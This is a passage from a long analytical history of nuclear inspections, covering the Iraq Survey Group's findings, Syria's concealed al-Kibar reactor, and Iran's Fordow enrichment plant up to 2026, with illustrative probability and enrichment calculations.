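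Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM who later led the Iraq Survey Group, said Iraq's decision to admit inspectors was a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). By itself, this was a weak indicator, because Iraq had also admitted inspectors in 1991, when it did have weapons to hide.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The United States created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003. According to the CIA, the group's first civilian adviser was David Kay, a former nuclear inspector. The group searched sites, studied captured documents and questioned senior officials in custody. Many of these officials feared prosecution and blamed people who were dead or had fled, so the group checked their statements against the documents where it could.

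| Claim in October 2002 (CIA) | Finding in 2004 (Iraq Survey Group) |
|---|---|
| 100–500 metric tons of chemical agent | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; a few old munitions remained |
| A biological program mostly larger than before the Gulf War | Iraq appears to have destroyed its weapons in 1991–1992; no direct evidence of a new program after 1996 |
| Mobile plants for biological agents | No evidence of any; two captured trailers were for making hydrogen |
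| A nuclear program under reconstruction | Saddam ended it in 1991; no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it |
| Up to a few dozen hidden Scud-type missiles | No evidence that Iraq kept any |
| Missiles with a range above 150 km | Confirmed; Iraq also had designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 km |

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz reports that American forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, but these dated from the 1980s, not from the recent production that the agencies had described.

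The group judged that Saddam meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan. It also learned that Iraq's security services had run secret laboratories around Baghdad, some with equipment that could have supported research on biological weapons. Iraq had never declared the laboratories, and neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had known about them. The group found no evidence of military weapons work there, but in the early 1990s the services had killed people by testing poisons on them.

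### Why Saddam kept obstructing inspectors

Before 1995 Iraq obstructed UNSCOM because it was hiding a biological program and a plant it hoped to use again. Its conduct after that is harder to explain. A common view is that Saddam wanted to keep his enemies in doubt. Duelfer's team found that Iraq had a policy of deliberate ambiguity, meant mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL reports that until late 2002 many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether Iraq had banned weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Duelfer testified that Saddam believed chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat by Iran and that his arsenal had stopped the Americans from overthrowing him in 1991. The essay *Beware of Dog* uses the FBI's interviews with Saddam after his capture to argue that he was bluffing.

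This evidence shows that Saddam valued the weapons, but it is weaker evidence of why he blocked inspectors. He could have feared Iran and wanted to rebuild his arsenal later without pretending that he still had one. His officers' ignorance could have been the result of ordinary secrecy. Iraq also kept telling the UN that it had no weapons left, which does not fit well with an attempt to frighten Iran.

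Koblentz argues that in the late 1990s Saddam was protecting the services that kept him in power, whose offices UNSCOM was searching. Saddam had reason to worry. Koblentz cites press reports of a $100 million CIA operation against him, and writes that Iraq listened in on the inspectors' supposedly secure calls and knew by early 1998 that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2004) quotes an officer who claimed to have intercepted Duelfer's conversations about removing Saddam. According to the officer, Iraq blocked inspectors after 1995 only when it saw a direct threat to the president.

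That second-hand claim is too sweeping, because in 1998 Iraqi officials also seized an air force document about old chemical bombs. But Koblentz's explanation fits the places where the worst confrontations happened, while the policy of doubt does not explain why Iraq was most defensive there. Koblentz's explanation fits Iraq's false statements less well. The Iraq Inquiry records that Iraq conceded in July 1998 that it had misled UNSCOM for two years about the destruction of missile engine parts.

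Both motives may have played a part. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam also assumed that the United States must know the true state of his programs, so he may have seen little risk that obstruction would convince Washington he was armed. Either motive would have given Iraq reason to block inspectors whether or not it had weapons, so its obstruction was weak evidence that it had them.

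### What an empty search shows

Before the war, the Washington Institute warned that imperfect inspections could create a false sense of security, as the IAEA's had in Iraq before 1990. The warning is sound if inspectors have little chance of finding anything. How much an empty search should change an observer's mind depends on that chance, as an illustrative calculation shows. The numbers are invented. Let p be the observer's belief that weapons exist, d the chance that one search would find them if they did, and n the number of empty searches. If the searches are independent and never produce false finds, the belief afterwards is

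p × (1 − d)^n / [p × (1 − d)^n + (1 − p)]

Suppose the observer starts out 80% confident that the weapons exist, and each search would find existing weapons 70% of the time. Three searches would then all miss them with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three find nothing, the observer's confidence falls to (0.8 × 0.027) / (0.8 × 0.027 + 0.2), or about 10%.

Now suppose the observer thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that each search has only a 10% chance of finding them. Three searches would miss the weapons 72.9% of the time, so the same three failed searches lower the observer's belief only from 80% to 0.5832 / (0.5832 + 0.2), or about 74%.

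The low figure may be correct. Iraq bugged the inspectors, and if it learned of all three visits in advance, the searches were not independent and should count for less than three independent ones. But an observer who chooses the figure after the search can keep any belief, whatever the search finds. Analysts did something like this when they explained away the wall in Curveball's story. To avoid this, they have to write down before a search what it could find and how likely it is to find it.

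The probability of detection also depends on what the inspectors are looking for. They missed the security services' laboratories for years, so a low estimate would have been right for a few rooms in Baghdad, but much harder to defend for hundreds of tons of chemical agent and the industry needed to make it.

The CIA made a further mistake in a memorandum on the mobile laboratories. It told a senior official that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden", but overlooked that the failed searches also made it less likely that the laboratories existed. Suppose the 80% belief that there are weapons is split evenly between badly hidden weapons, which a search finds 70% of the time, and well-hidden ones, which it finds 10% of the time. After three empty searches, the probability that any existing weapons are well hidden rises from 50% to 96%, but the probability that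 there are any falls from 80% to 60%.

### Innocence without records

A state that has destroyed its weapons without keeping records can offer only testimony and scrap metal as evidence. The Iraq Survey Group could search the whole country and held Iraq's leaders in custody, but it still could not fully account for the weapons. Iraq had declared 157 biological bombs, and the group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132, which left up to 25 unconfirmed. The group also had no clear account of the destruction of the bulk agent. If an occupying army could not settle these questions, Iraq could hardly have settled them for UNMOVIC in four months.

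Iraq's attempts to cooperate could increase suspicion. In his speech to the Security Council, Powell cited an intercepted order from one Republican Guard commander to another to remove references to "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. He took it as proof of concealment, though the wording alone could not show why the references were being removed. A later Pentagon study concluded that he had misread an effort to clear away remnants of the old programs, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*.

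The CIA reached a similar conclusion in a 2006 review, *Misreading Intentions*, which the research group National Security Archive (2012) obtained six years later. *Misreading Intentions* describes "clumsy but genuine" Iraqi moves towards openness that seemed to confirm that Iraq was hiding something (quoted in Time). The CIA also judged that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate" (quoted in PJ Media, 2012).

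Iraq caused much of this suspicion by continuing to give the UN false information about its old biological agent until the 2003 invasion. Inspectors who catch a state in one lie have good reason to doubt its next statement. But if they treat every lie about the past as evidence of current weapons, the state cannot clear itself and has little reason to start telling the truth.

Ritter had proposed in 2000 that the Security Council judge Iraq by whether it still had a working weapons capability, instead of demanding proof of what had happened to every old item. Inspectors can look for factories, staff and purchases even when the records are gone. But such a judgment would not stay true without continued monitoring. The Iraq Survey Group thought that by 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months of deciding to.

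## Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, 2001 to today

While American teams searched Iraq in 2003 and 2004 for weapons that no longer existed, neighboring Syria was building a nuclear reactor near al-Kibar, beside the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Syria had not declared the reactor to the IAEA, although its safeguards agreement under the NPT required it to.

American officials described the reactor to reporters on 24 April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed it. According to the transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), construction probably began in 2001 and was almost finished by August 2007. The reactor used graphite to slow neutrons, which lets natural uranium sustain a chain reaction, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant like the one Iraq had hidden. In such a reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium,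 which chemists can separate from the used fuel in a process called reprocessing. The officials said that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years, and that Syria's was similar in size and design to the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes its plutonium.

### How the builders disguised it

A reactor of this type usually has a recognizable outline, heavy ventilation, a large electricity supply and, most importantly, a cooling system, all of which can be seen from above. None of these were visible at the finished building at al-Kibar.

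The builders first put up a reactor hall that looked like Yongbyon's, then added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which changed its outline. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) supports this account, based on a photograph of the bombed building. Much of the building was underground, so it looked smaller from above than it was. It stood in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

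No power lines left the site, because the reactor was not designed to produce electricity. Incoming power ran through buried high-voltage equipment, much as it had at Iraq's Tarmiya plant. Neither the American officials nor the IAEA mentions a security fence or air defences.

Cooling was the hardest thing to hide. The IAEA estimated the reactor's heat output at 25 MW or more. Warming a litre of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,180 joules, so if the cooling water warmed by 10 degrees on its way through (an assumed figure), a 25 MW reactor would have needed 25,000,000 / (4,180 × 10), or about 600 litres a second. A cooling tower would have been easy to see, so the builders instead piped water up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank and returned the hot water through a separate pipe.

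The builders could not bury the pump house on the riverbank, but a pump house can have many innocent purposes. It was one of the last parts they built, and they finished its exterior only in early August 2007, a month before the strike. A running reactor would have released warm water into the river, which an infrared camera might have detected, but this reactor never ran.

Syria disguised the building to look ordinary, but it seems to have had no cover activity there to explain a large building in a remote canyon. Iraq, by contrast, claimed that its Al Hakam site produced animal feed.

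### From North Korean visitors to photographs of the inside

The first clues to the reactor were contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials. In 2001 the United States obtained information that made sense of older reports, and analysts concluded that the two groups had been working together since about 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear-related, because of who was taking part, but they did not know where the work was being done.

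In 2005, US intelligence analysts received indications of a joint project between Syria and North Korea somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building they could not identify. The only good older images showed the building after its exterior was complete, so the analysts still could not tell what it was for.

In spring 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. They showed the reactor vessel's steel liner before installation, and rows of vertical tubes for control rods and fuel in a pattern like that of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. U.S. officials would not say who had taken the photographs or how the United States had got them.

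Someone could have taken the photographs of the reactor's interior at Yongbyon, so the analysts had to link them to the building in Syria. They first matched the windows and doors in the exterior photographs with those in satellite images. For the interior, they traced a route from a crawlspace beside the reactor to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct running out of it, and found the same duct in the satellite images. They also considered other uses for the building, but the site lacked the turbines and fuel storage of an oil-fired power station and the outgoing pipes of an irrigation or water treatment works. American analysts had never tested Curveball's story about Iraq this strictly.

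### Sure of the reactor, less sure of the bomb

The officials told reporters how confident they were in each of four judgments they had given President Bush. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, and that North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the strike they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor, though their confidence rose afterwards. They had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program.

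The last rating puzzled the reporters, because the officials also said they believed the reactor was for weapons. The officials explained that a confidence level described how much evidence they had. They had inferred the purpose mainly by elimination, since the reactor could not supply electricity and was poorly suited to research. But they had not detected work on a bomb, could not say where the fuel would come from, and had found no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar, though one of them conceded that the project "makes no sense" without reprocessing.

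An official said that the agencies had learned from "previous experience" to separate evidence from assessment. He did not name Iraq, but the October 2002 estimate is the obvious example. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, made the distinction less clearly. It said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

### The strike and the removal of the ruins

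Israel bombed the reactor early on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The American government had considered diplomacy, backed by the threat of force, to make Syria dismantle it. Israel thought the danger too great and decided on its own to attack. The United States briefed 22 members of Congress that autumn but said nothing in public, because it feared Syria would feel pressure to retaliate. Israel did not admit to the strike until 2018 (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

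Syria began clearing the site within weeks. Workers covered the exposed reactor vessel with tarpaulins, did much of the work at night, and opened holes in the building, probably to take out heavy equipment. On 10 October they blew up what was left.

The demolition destroyed the lighter parts of the building but left the reinforced concrete standing, so satellites could briefly see the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for used fuel. All were where analysts had expected them to be, based on the photographs. By the end of October Syria had buried everything under earth, and it later put a metal-framed building on top.

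The clearing still worked against the IAEA, which had not yet heard about the reactor. The agency's director general told its board of the allegations on 2 June 2008, seven months after Syria buried the remains. The agency later said it regretted receiving the information late and the use of force before it could establish the facts. If the United States had shared the photographs in spring 2007, inspectors could have asked to visit the reactor while it was still standing. But Syria could have refused, or stalled while it finished the work. The officials thought the reactor could start at any time after early August, although it probably needed weeks or months of testing first.

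### What inspectors learned from one visit

Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and told them it had been a military building connected with missiles. The IAEA compared this and Syria's other explanations with what its inspectors had seen, satellite images and trade documents.

| Syria's explanation | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|
| The building was for missiles | Its layout, materials and openings did not suit missile work, which would not have needed so much river water |
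| The pumps supplied a water treatment plant 5 km away | The pumps had no connection to that plant until after the bombing |
| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and all the river pumps were running during the visit |
| The uranium particles came from Israel's missiles | The particles' form and distribution made this improbable |
| Barite, a mineral that can make concrete a better radiation shield, was for hospital treatment rooms | Shipping papers said it was for acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing |

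The water pipes were particularly strong evidence because older satellite images showed their layout before the strike. After the strike, Syria removed sections of the pipe that led back to the river and laid a new pipe to the treatment plant. Its explanation that the pumps supplied the plant was therefore true in 2008, but had not been true before the strike in 2007.

The inspectors' environmental samples contained graphite, stainless steel and chemically processed natural uranium. The graphite particles were too small to show whether they were pure enough for a reactor, and the steel had other possible uses. The uranium was harder to explain, because munitions that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and has a different mix of isotopes. The IAEA could not establish where the particles had come from. The Americans believed that the reactor had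 never held fuel, so the uranium may have arrived on equipment or clothing from another site.

Inspectors did better at a small research reactor that Syria had declared, where they found unexpected uranium particles in 2008 and 2009. Syria blamed reference materials or a transport container, but further samples did not support either explanation. It then admitted that its scientists had prepared tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it. Inspectors could keep returning to this reactor, unlike al-Kibar, and by May 2011 the agency was satisfied with Syria's revised explanation.

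### The special inspection that the IAEA never demanded

After the June 2008 visit, the IAEA repeatedly asked for access to the debris, to construction documents and to three other locations reportedly connected with the reactor. Syria replied that these places were military and not nuclear, so it did not have to show them. The agency answered that its safeguards agreement with Syria had no exemption for military sites, and offered arrangements to protect Syrian secrets.

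The agency could still have requested a special inspection, but it never did. Syria's information seems to have been poor enough to justify one, since the agency wrote that Syria's statements lacked detail and documents and that it could not confirm them. The agency's May 2011 report does not mention the option, so its reasons for not using it must be inferred from the circumstances.

Syria could have refused a special inspection, as North Korea did in 1993, and it had already refused several ordinary requests. Inspectors would also have had less to find at al-Kibar, because Syria had removed much of the equipment and buried the rest.

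The board was divided too. The Carnegie Endowment reports that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, did not think evidence that the site was "very likely" a reactor was enough to find Syria in non-compliance. A director general who demanded a special inspection could not have counted on the board's united support if Syria refused.

The case for demanding a special inspection was fairly strong. If Syria had agreed, inspectors could have taken samples at the three other locations. If it had refused, the refusal itself would have been a violation, which governments could have judged without deciding what the building at al-Kibar had been. The demand would also have tested Syria's claim that military sites were exempt.

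In May 2011 the agency concluded from the evidence it had that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It added that safeguards work could not provide absolute proof, and that it had to draw reasonable inferences. In June the board found Syria in breach of its obligations, with some states abstaining. The case went to the Security Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General* (2011), but Syria still did not explain itself.

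### What a new government revealed

In 2024, Bashar al-Assad's government let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors take samples at the three locations related to al-Kibar, according to GPS Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog says finds uranium particles at Syria site*. The government fell that December. The samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium. The Arms Control Association (2025) reports that some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. The new government said it could not explain the particles and gave the IAEA unrestricted access.

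The particles had probably been there for years. If so, a special inspection before 2011 might have found them and given the board evidence of nuclear work at a second location.

On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site that was not one of the three, and invited inspectors to see it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, visited in August. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal that no inspector had known about. Finished fuel rods made up 55 tonnes of it, and the rest was scrap and waste. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Grossi later said his team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium.

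Intelligence services may have known about the site in Syria's letter. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) describes a "Site 99" that Israel and the United States had watched for two years. Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the al-Kibar project there. According to Ynetnews, the IAEA has not said whether Site 99 is the site in the letter. If it is, the American information was imperfect, because a week before Grossi's visit US officials were describing the material as yellowcake, a powder refined from ore (Arms Control Association, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

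Syrian workers dug up part of the buried cooling system at al-Kibar, and inspectors examined it on 29 August. Three days later the IAEA reported that the system was consistent with a reactor's, and confirmed that Syria had been building a gas-cooled graphite reactor there. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), the agency also said that one of the three related locations had been used for processing uranium or making fuel, another for storing construction material, and the third for storing material and for "planned reprocessing activities".

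These findings supply two of the missing pieces of evidence that kept American confidence low in 2008: Syria had a source of fuel, and it planned to separate plutonium. A country without nuclear power stations had little civilian reason to separate plutonium, so the American belief about the reactor's purpose now looks much better supported. The published findings include no evidence of work on a bomb itself. Grossi said that the reactor's design was very efficient for making weapons material, but that "intentions cannot be judged".

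On 9 September 2026 the board decided that Syria was no longer in breach of its obligations, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* reports that the agency was still waiting for results from its latest environmental samples, and that the draft resolution encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi for further updates.

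Syria intends to keep the uranium, which IAEA cameras now monitor. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past*, an opinion piece, points out that the country has no technical need for it, because its only research reactor runs on small amounts of highly enriched uranium. An Israeli official told Ynetnews that Israel would not agree to the material staying where it was. Grossi said the decision was Syria's, as long as the agency knew where the uranium was "until the last gram".

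## Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, 2002 to today

Assad's Syria let inspectors see the ruins of al-Kibar once, while Iran gave them access to its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, for 22 years. Iran also admitted them for more than 15 years to a second plant, at Fordow, which it had begun in secret. Inspectors have not returned to either plant since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

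Both plants use centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, which drives the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 outwards and leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect more than a hundred in a cascade, where each stage enriches it further. Centrifuges need much less space and electricity than Iraq's magnetic separators did, so they are easier to hide.

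### Natanz and the Kalaye Electric workshop

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed a secret nuclear site under construction at Natanz, in central Iran. It turned out to be an underground enrichment plant. American officials said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that once the plant was public, Iran had to declare it and let inspectors in.

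Iran had not clearly broken any rule by building Natanz without telling the IAEA. Under the original version of Code 3.1, a clause in its arrangements with the agency, Iran normally had to report a new plant only 180 days before uranium was due to arrive, so a state could lawfully build almost an entire plant in secret. In February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, modified Code 3.1, which required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one.

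Iran also claimed that it had developed its centrifuges without testing them with uranium. Inspectors doubted this and asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that Iran said had only made centrifuge parts. Iran put them off for months. When it agreed in August 2003, the inspectors saw that workers had considerably altered the building since March.

The swipes picked up particles of enriched uranium anyway. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with imported uranium gas. It had earlier hidden the tests by telling the agency that 1.9 kg of missing gas had leaked from its cylinders.

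The swipes exposed a false account of the workshop. They also picked up some highly enriched particles, which initially suggested that Iran had already made material close to bomb grade. Iran blamed second-hand imported parts. In 2005, after comparing the particles with samples from Pakistani equipment, the IAEA concluded that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin for most of them.

### Why Iran wanted a second plant

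Iran could not easily use the Natanz plant to make a bomb while inspectors were there. The inspectors would notice if Iran raised the enrichment level, and if Iran expelled them, other governments would assume it was building a bomb. American officials reasoned that if Iran wanted the option of a bomb, it would build another secret plant, and their intelligence services went looking for one.

Iran gave a different reason for the Fordow plant in a letter quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Iran said foreign governments were threatening to attack Natanz. Its atomic energy organization had therefore asked for one of the "contingency centers" that the country was preparing for various organizations, so that enrichment could continue if Natanz was bombed.

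The Fordow plant is about 20 km north of Qom. The New York Times, quoted in The National's *US sees nuclear revelations from Iran as source of leverage*, reported that the complex was inside a mountain on property controlled by the Revolutionary Guards. IPS reported that Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's atomic energy organization, said the site had been a military ammunition dump.

Fordow's location, inside a mountain on a military site, fits both explanations. Rock protects centrifuges from bombs and hides them from satellites, and would do the same for a data center. Guards are also expected at a military site. Iran's silence towards the IAEA fits the American explanation better, because a backup plant would still have worked as a backup if inspectors had known about it. But a government that fears an air raid also has some reason not to tell an international agency where its backup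 plant is.

### Tunnels without a known purpose

Commercial satellite images showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. American intelligence constantly watched Fordow and many other sites because they had tunnels, according to IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009). A tunnel can also hold missiles, ammunition or a command post, so analysts could not identify an enrichment plant by watching the entrance.

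American officials said in September 2009 that they had known "from the very beginning" that Iran intended the site for centrifuges. They would not say how they knew or what year they meant. The IAEA later reported that several governments had given it extensive details of the plant's design, which matched what inspectors found inside. Satellites cannot photograph the layout of an underground hall, so many of these details probably came from people, documents or intercepted messages.

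It is less clear when the Americans became sure about Fordow. According to an intelligence source cited by IPS who had seen the full text of the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, the estimate discussed how important secret enrichment would be to an Iranian bomb but mentioned no evidence of a second site. Either very few people were allowed to know about Fordow in 2007, or the Americans only suspected it. The officials claimed to have had a "very strong basis" for their case only in the few months before they announced it.

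They had deliberately waited for construction to reach a point where Iran could not plausibly deny what the building was for. One official said it would have been "a terrible mistake" to disclose the plant prematurely, because a building at such an early stage could have had several uses. Another said they had also learned that governments have to present such intelligence in a very credible way. But the delay let Iran nearly finish the building before anyone challenged it.

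On Monday 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to build "a new pilot fuel enrichment plant", but gave few other details. The Americans believed Iran had found out that the plant was no longer secret, though they would not say how. On Thursday the American, British and French intelligence services briefed the agency in Vienna, and on Friday the three countries' leaders told the public. They had meant to raise the matter early in any talks with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. Talks were due on 1 October, so the letter probably brought the announcement forward by no more than a few weeks.

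### The first inspection

Inspectors entered Fordow on 26 October, five weeks after Iran's letter. Iran let them examine every part of the plant, photograph the pipework and take swipe samples. They found space for 16 cascades, or about 3,000 centrifuges. The mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets were in place but not connected, and no centrifuges had arrived. A separate building held transformers and water chillers.

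The inspection of Fordow went well compared with that of al-Kibar, which Syria had buried before the IAEA heard of it. The agency saw Fordow intact, before it had enriched any uranium. Inspectors established what the plant was, but not when or why Iran had decided to build it, so the agency asked to meet the project manager and designers and to see the original drawings.

The agency also told Iran that the newly revealed plant reduced its confidence that there were no others. Iran replied that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. The agency then asked whether Iran had *decided* to build any, as the strict version of Code 3.1 entitled it to do.

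On 27 November 2009, the IAEA's board adopted a resolution on Iran, and the agency's new director general, Yukiya Amano, forwarded it to the Security Council (Amano 2009). Iran's envoy responded that Iran would stop cooperating beyond what it was legally required to do, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

### Whether Iran had to report the plant

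In March 2007, in response to UN sanctions, Iran had announced that it would stop applying modified Code 3.1 and return to the 180-day rule. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. If Iran was free to do this, its letter disclosed Fordow earlier than required. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, and Salehi said it had not been obliged to disclose the plant for another year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*.

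The IAEA replied that a state cannot change such an arrangement on its own, so Iran was still bound by it. American officials argued that even if Iran's withdrawal in March 2007 was valid, Iran had broken the rule because it began building Fordow before then.

Iran disputed that date. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reports an Iranian statement that construction had begun only in 2008, and notes that the Americans refused to give specific evidence for an earlier start. Iran then told the IAEA in writing that it had assigned the site to its atomic energy organization in the second half of 2007. It said the tunnels were older because the military had prepared them in advance. The satellite images were consistent with this account, since images of a tunnel cannot show when someone decided how to use it. Several governments told the IAEA that design work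 on the plant had begun in 2006, but they did not publish their evidence.

Iran was in the right only if it could both withdraw from the rule unilaterally and show that it had chosen Fordow after withdrawing. The IAEA rejected the first claim, so it did not have to settle the second. It found that even by Iran's own dates, waiting until September 2009 to report the plant was "inconsistent with its obligations". That wording is milder than "non-compliance", the term that normally leads to referral to the Security Council.

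The agency had the better argument, because otherwise a state that wanted to hide a new plant could cancel its duty to report it at any time. But the agency could not make Iran follow the rule, and Iran still denied being bound by it.

### What 3,000 centrifuges could do

American officials said 3,000 centrifuges were too few to make commercial sense but the right number to produce enough uranium for "a bomb or two a year". The research group BASIC (2009) reported that analysts agreed the plant was too small for a nuclear energy program.

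Fordow was too small to keep a power reactor supplied with fuel. At Natanz, about 4,000 working centrifuges were producing roughly 2 kg of low-enriched uranium a day. At that rate, the 3,000 planned for Fordow would have made 1.5 kg a day, or about 550 kg a year. A large power reactor uses around 20 tonnes of fuel a year, so Fordow would have needed more than 35 years to produce one year's supply. Even the much smaller 360-megawatt reactor that Iran planned at Darkhovin would have used about 7 tonnes a year, which Fordow would have taken about 13 years to produce.

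The second half depends on what Iran put into the machines. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). To make P kg of product with a share p of uranium-235, from F kg of feed with share f, leaving W kg of waste with share w, a plant must do

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, does 0.8 separative work units (SWU) a year, a plausible round figure, then 3,000 of them do 2,400 SWU a year.

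Enriching natural uranium to 90% takes 193 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of product if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. One bomb takes about 5,400 SWU, so Fordow would have needed more than two years to make the material. If Iran had instead started with uranium enriched to 3.5% and left 0.7% in the waste, each kilogram would have taken only 54 SWU, because most of the separative work would already have been done at Natanz. One bomb would then have taken about 1,500 SWU, and Fordow could have made material for 1.6 bombs a year.

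The officials' figure is therefore right if Fordow ran on low-enriched uranium. Iran needed about 890 kg of it per bomb and had produced more than that at Natanz by October 2009, but the stock was under the IAEA's cameras and seals. Iran could not have moved it to Fordow without the agency detecting it. A secret route would have required natural uranium the agency did not know about, a hidden plant to turn it into gas, and more time. Fordow gave Iran part of what it needed for a secret bomb, and would have been most dangerous if Iran had decided to expel the inspectors and build a bomb as fast as it could.

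The fuel calculation weakens Iran's explanation less than the officials suggested. A backup meant to keep enrichment going after an attack only needed to preserve the machines and skills, not supply a power station, and a plant with 3,000 centrifuges is consistent with that purpose.

### The archive taken in 2018

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files on Iran's past weapons work. American researchers who studied some of them reported that Fordow had begun as part of the Amad Plan, Iran's organized nuclear weapons program of the early 2000s. In the documents, the plant was called Al Ghadir and was meant to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year.

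If the documents are genuine, they contradict Iran's account that its atomic energy organization took over a military tunnel in 2007. They would also explain the construction visible in satellite images from 2002 to 2004 and support the American claim that Iran planned the plant while the strict reporting rule applied.

Iran called the archive a fabrication, and Israel, which was campaigning against the 2015 nuclear agreement, chose which parts of it outsiders could see. The plans in the papers date from before late 2003, when Iran halted its weapons program, according to the 2007 American estimate. The papers are strong evidence of why Iran started digging but weaker evidence of what it meant to do with Fordow by 2009, since a government can shelve a weapons program and keep the tunnel in case it changes its mind.

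### Fordow under inspection

Under the 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran promised not to enrich uranium or keep nuclear material at Fordow for 15 years. It could keep about 1,000 centrifuges in one half of the plant for other purposes, and inspectors could ask for access every day.

The agreement also dealt with plants nobody had found yet. Inspectors monitored the production of uranium ore concentrate and the workshops that made rotors and bellows, the moving parts of a centrifuge. A secret plant needs both centrifuges and uranium, so if the agency can account for every rotor and every drum of concentrate, a state has to hide an entire supply chain as well as the plant itself.

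The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to break its limits a year later. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (7 November 2019) dealt specifically with Fordow because Iran was resuming enrichment there. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the agreement.

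Inspectors could still see much of what happened at Fordow itself. In late 2021 they confirmed that a cascade of 166 IR-6 centrifuges, a much more powerful model, had begun enriching uranium to 20%. The International Crisis Group notes that Iran agreed to more frequent visits. A year later Iran announced that it was enriching to 60% there, in response to another IAEA board resolution.

In January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced and found that Iran had changed the connections between two IR-6 centrifuge cascades without telling the agency. Swipe samples taken the next day contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, close to bomb grade. Iran said the level had fluctuated by accident when it switched the cascades to producing 60% enriched uranium.

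The explanation was possible, since enrichment can briefly overshoot while operators adjust the flow of gas. A particle shows the highest level the uranium reached, but not how much of it there was, so inspectors could not tell from the swipes whether Iran had made a few grams by accident or run a deliberate trial. By May the agency had found Iran's account "not inconsistent" with its information and had no further questions. Inspectors had discovered the changed pipework at once and the particles within weeks because they already had access to the plant, whereas at Kalaye Electric they had needed months just to take a sample.

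### The strikes and the missing uranium

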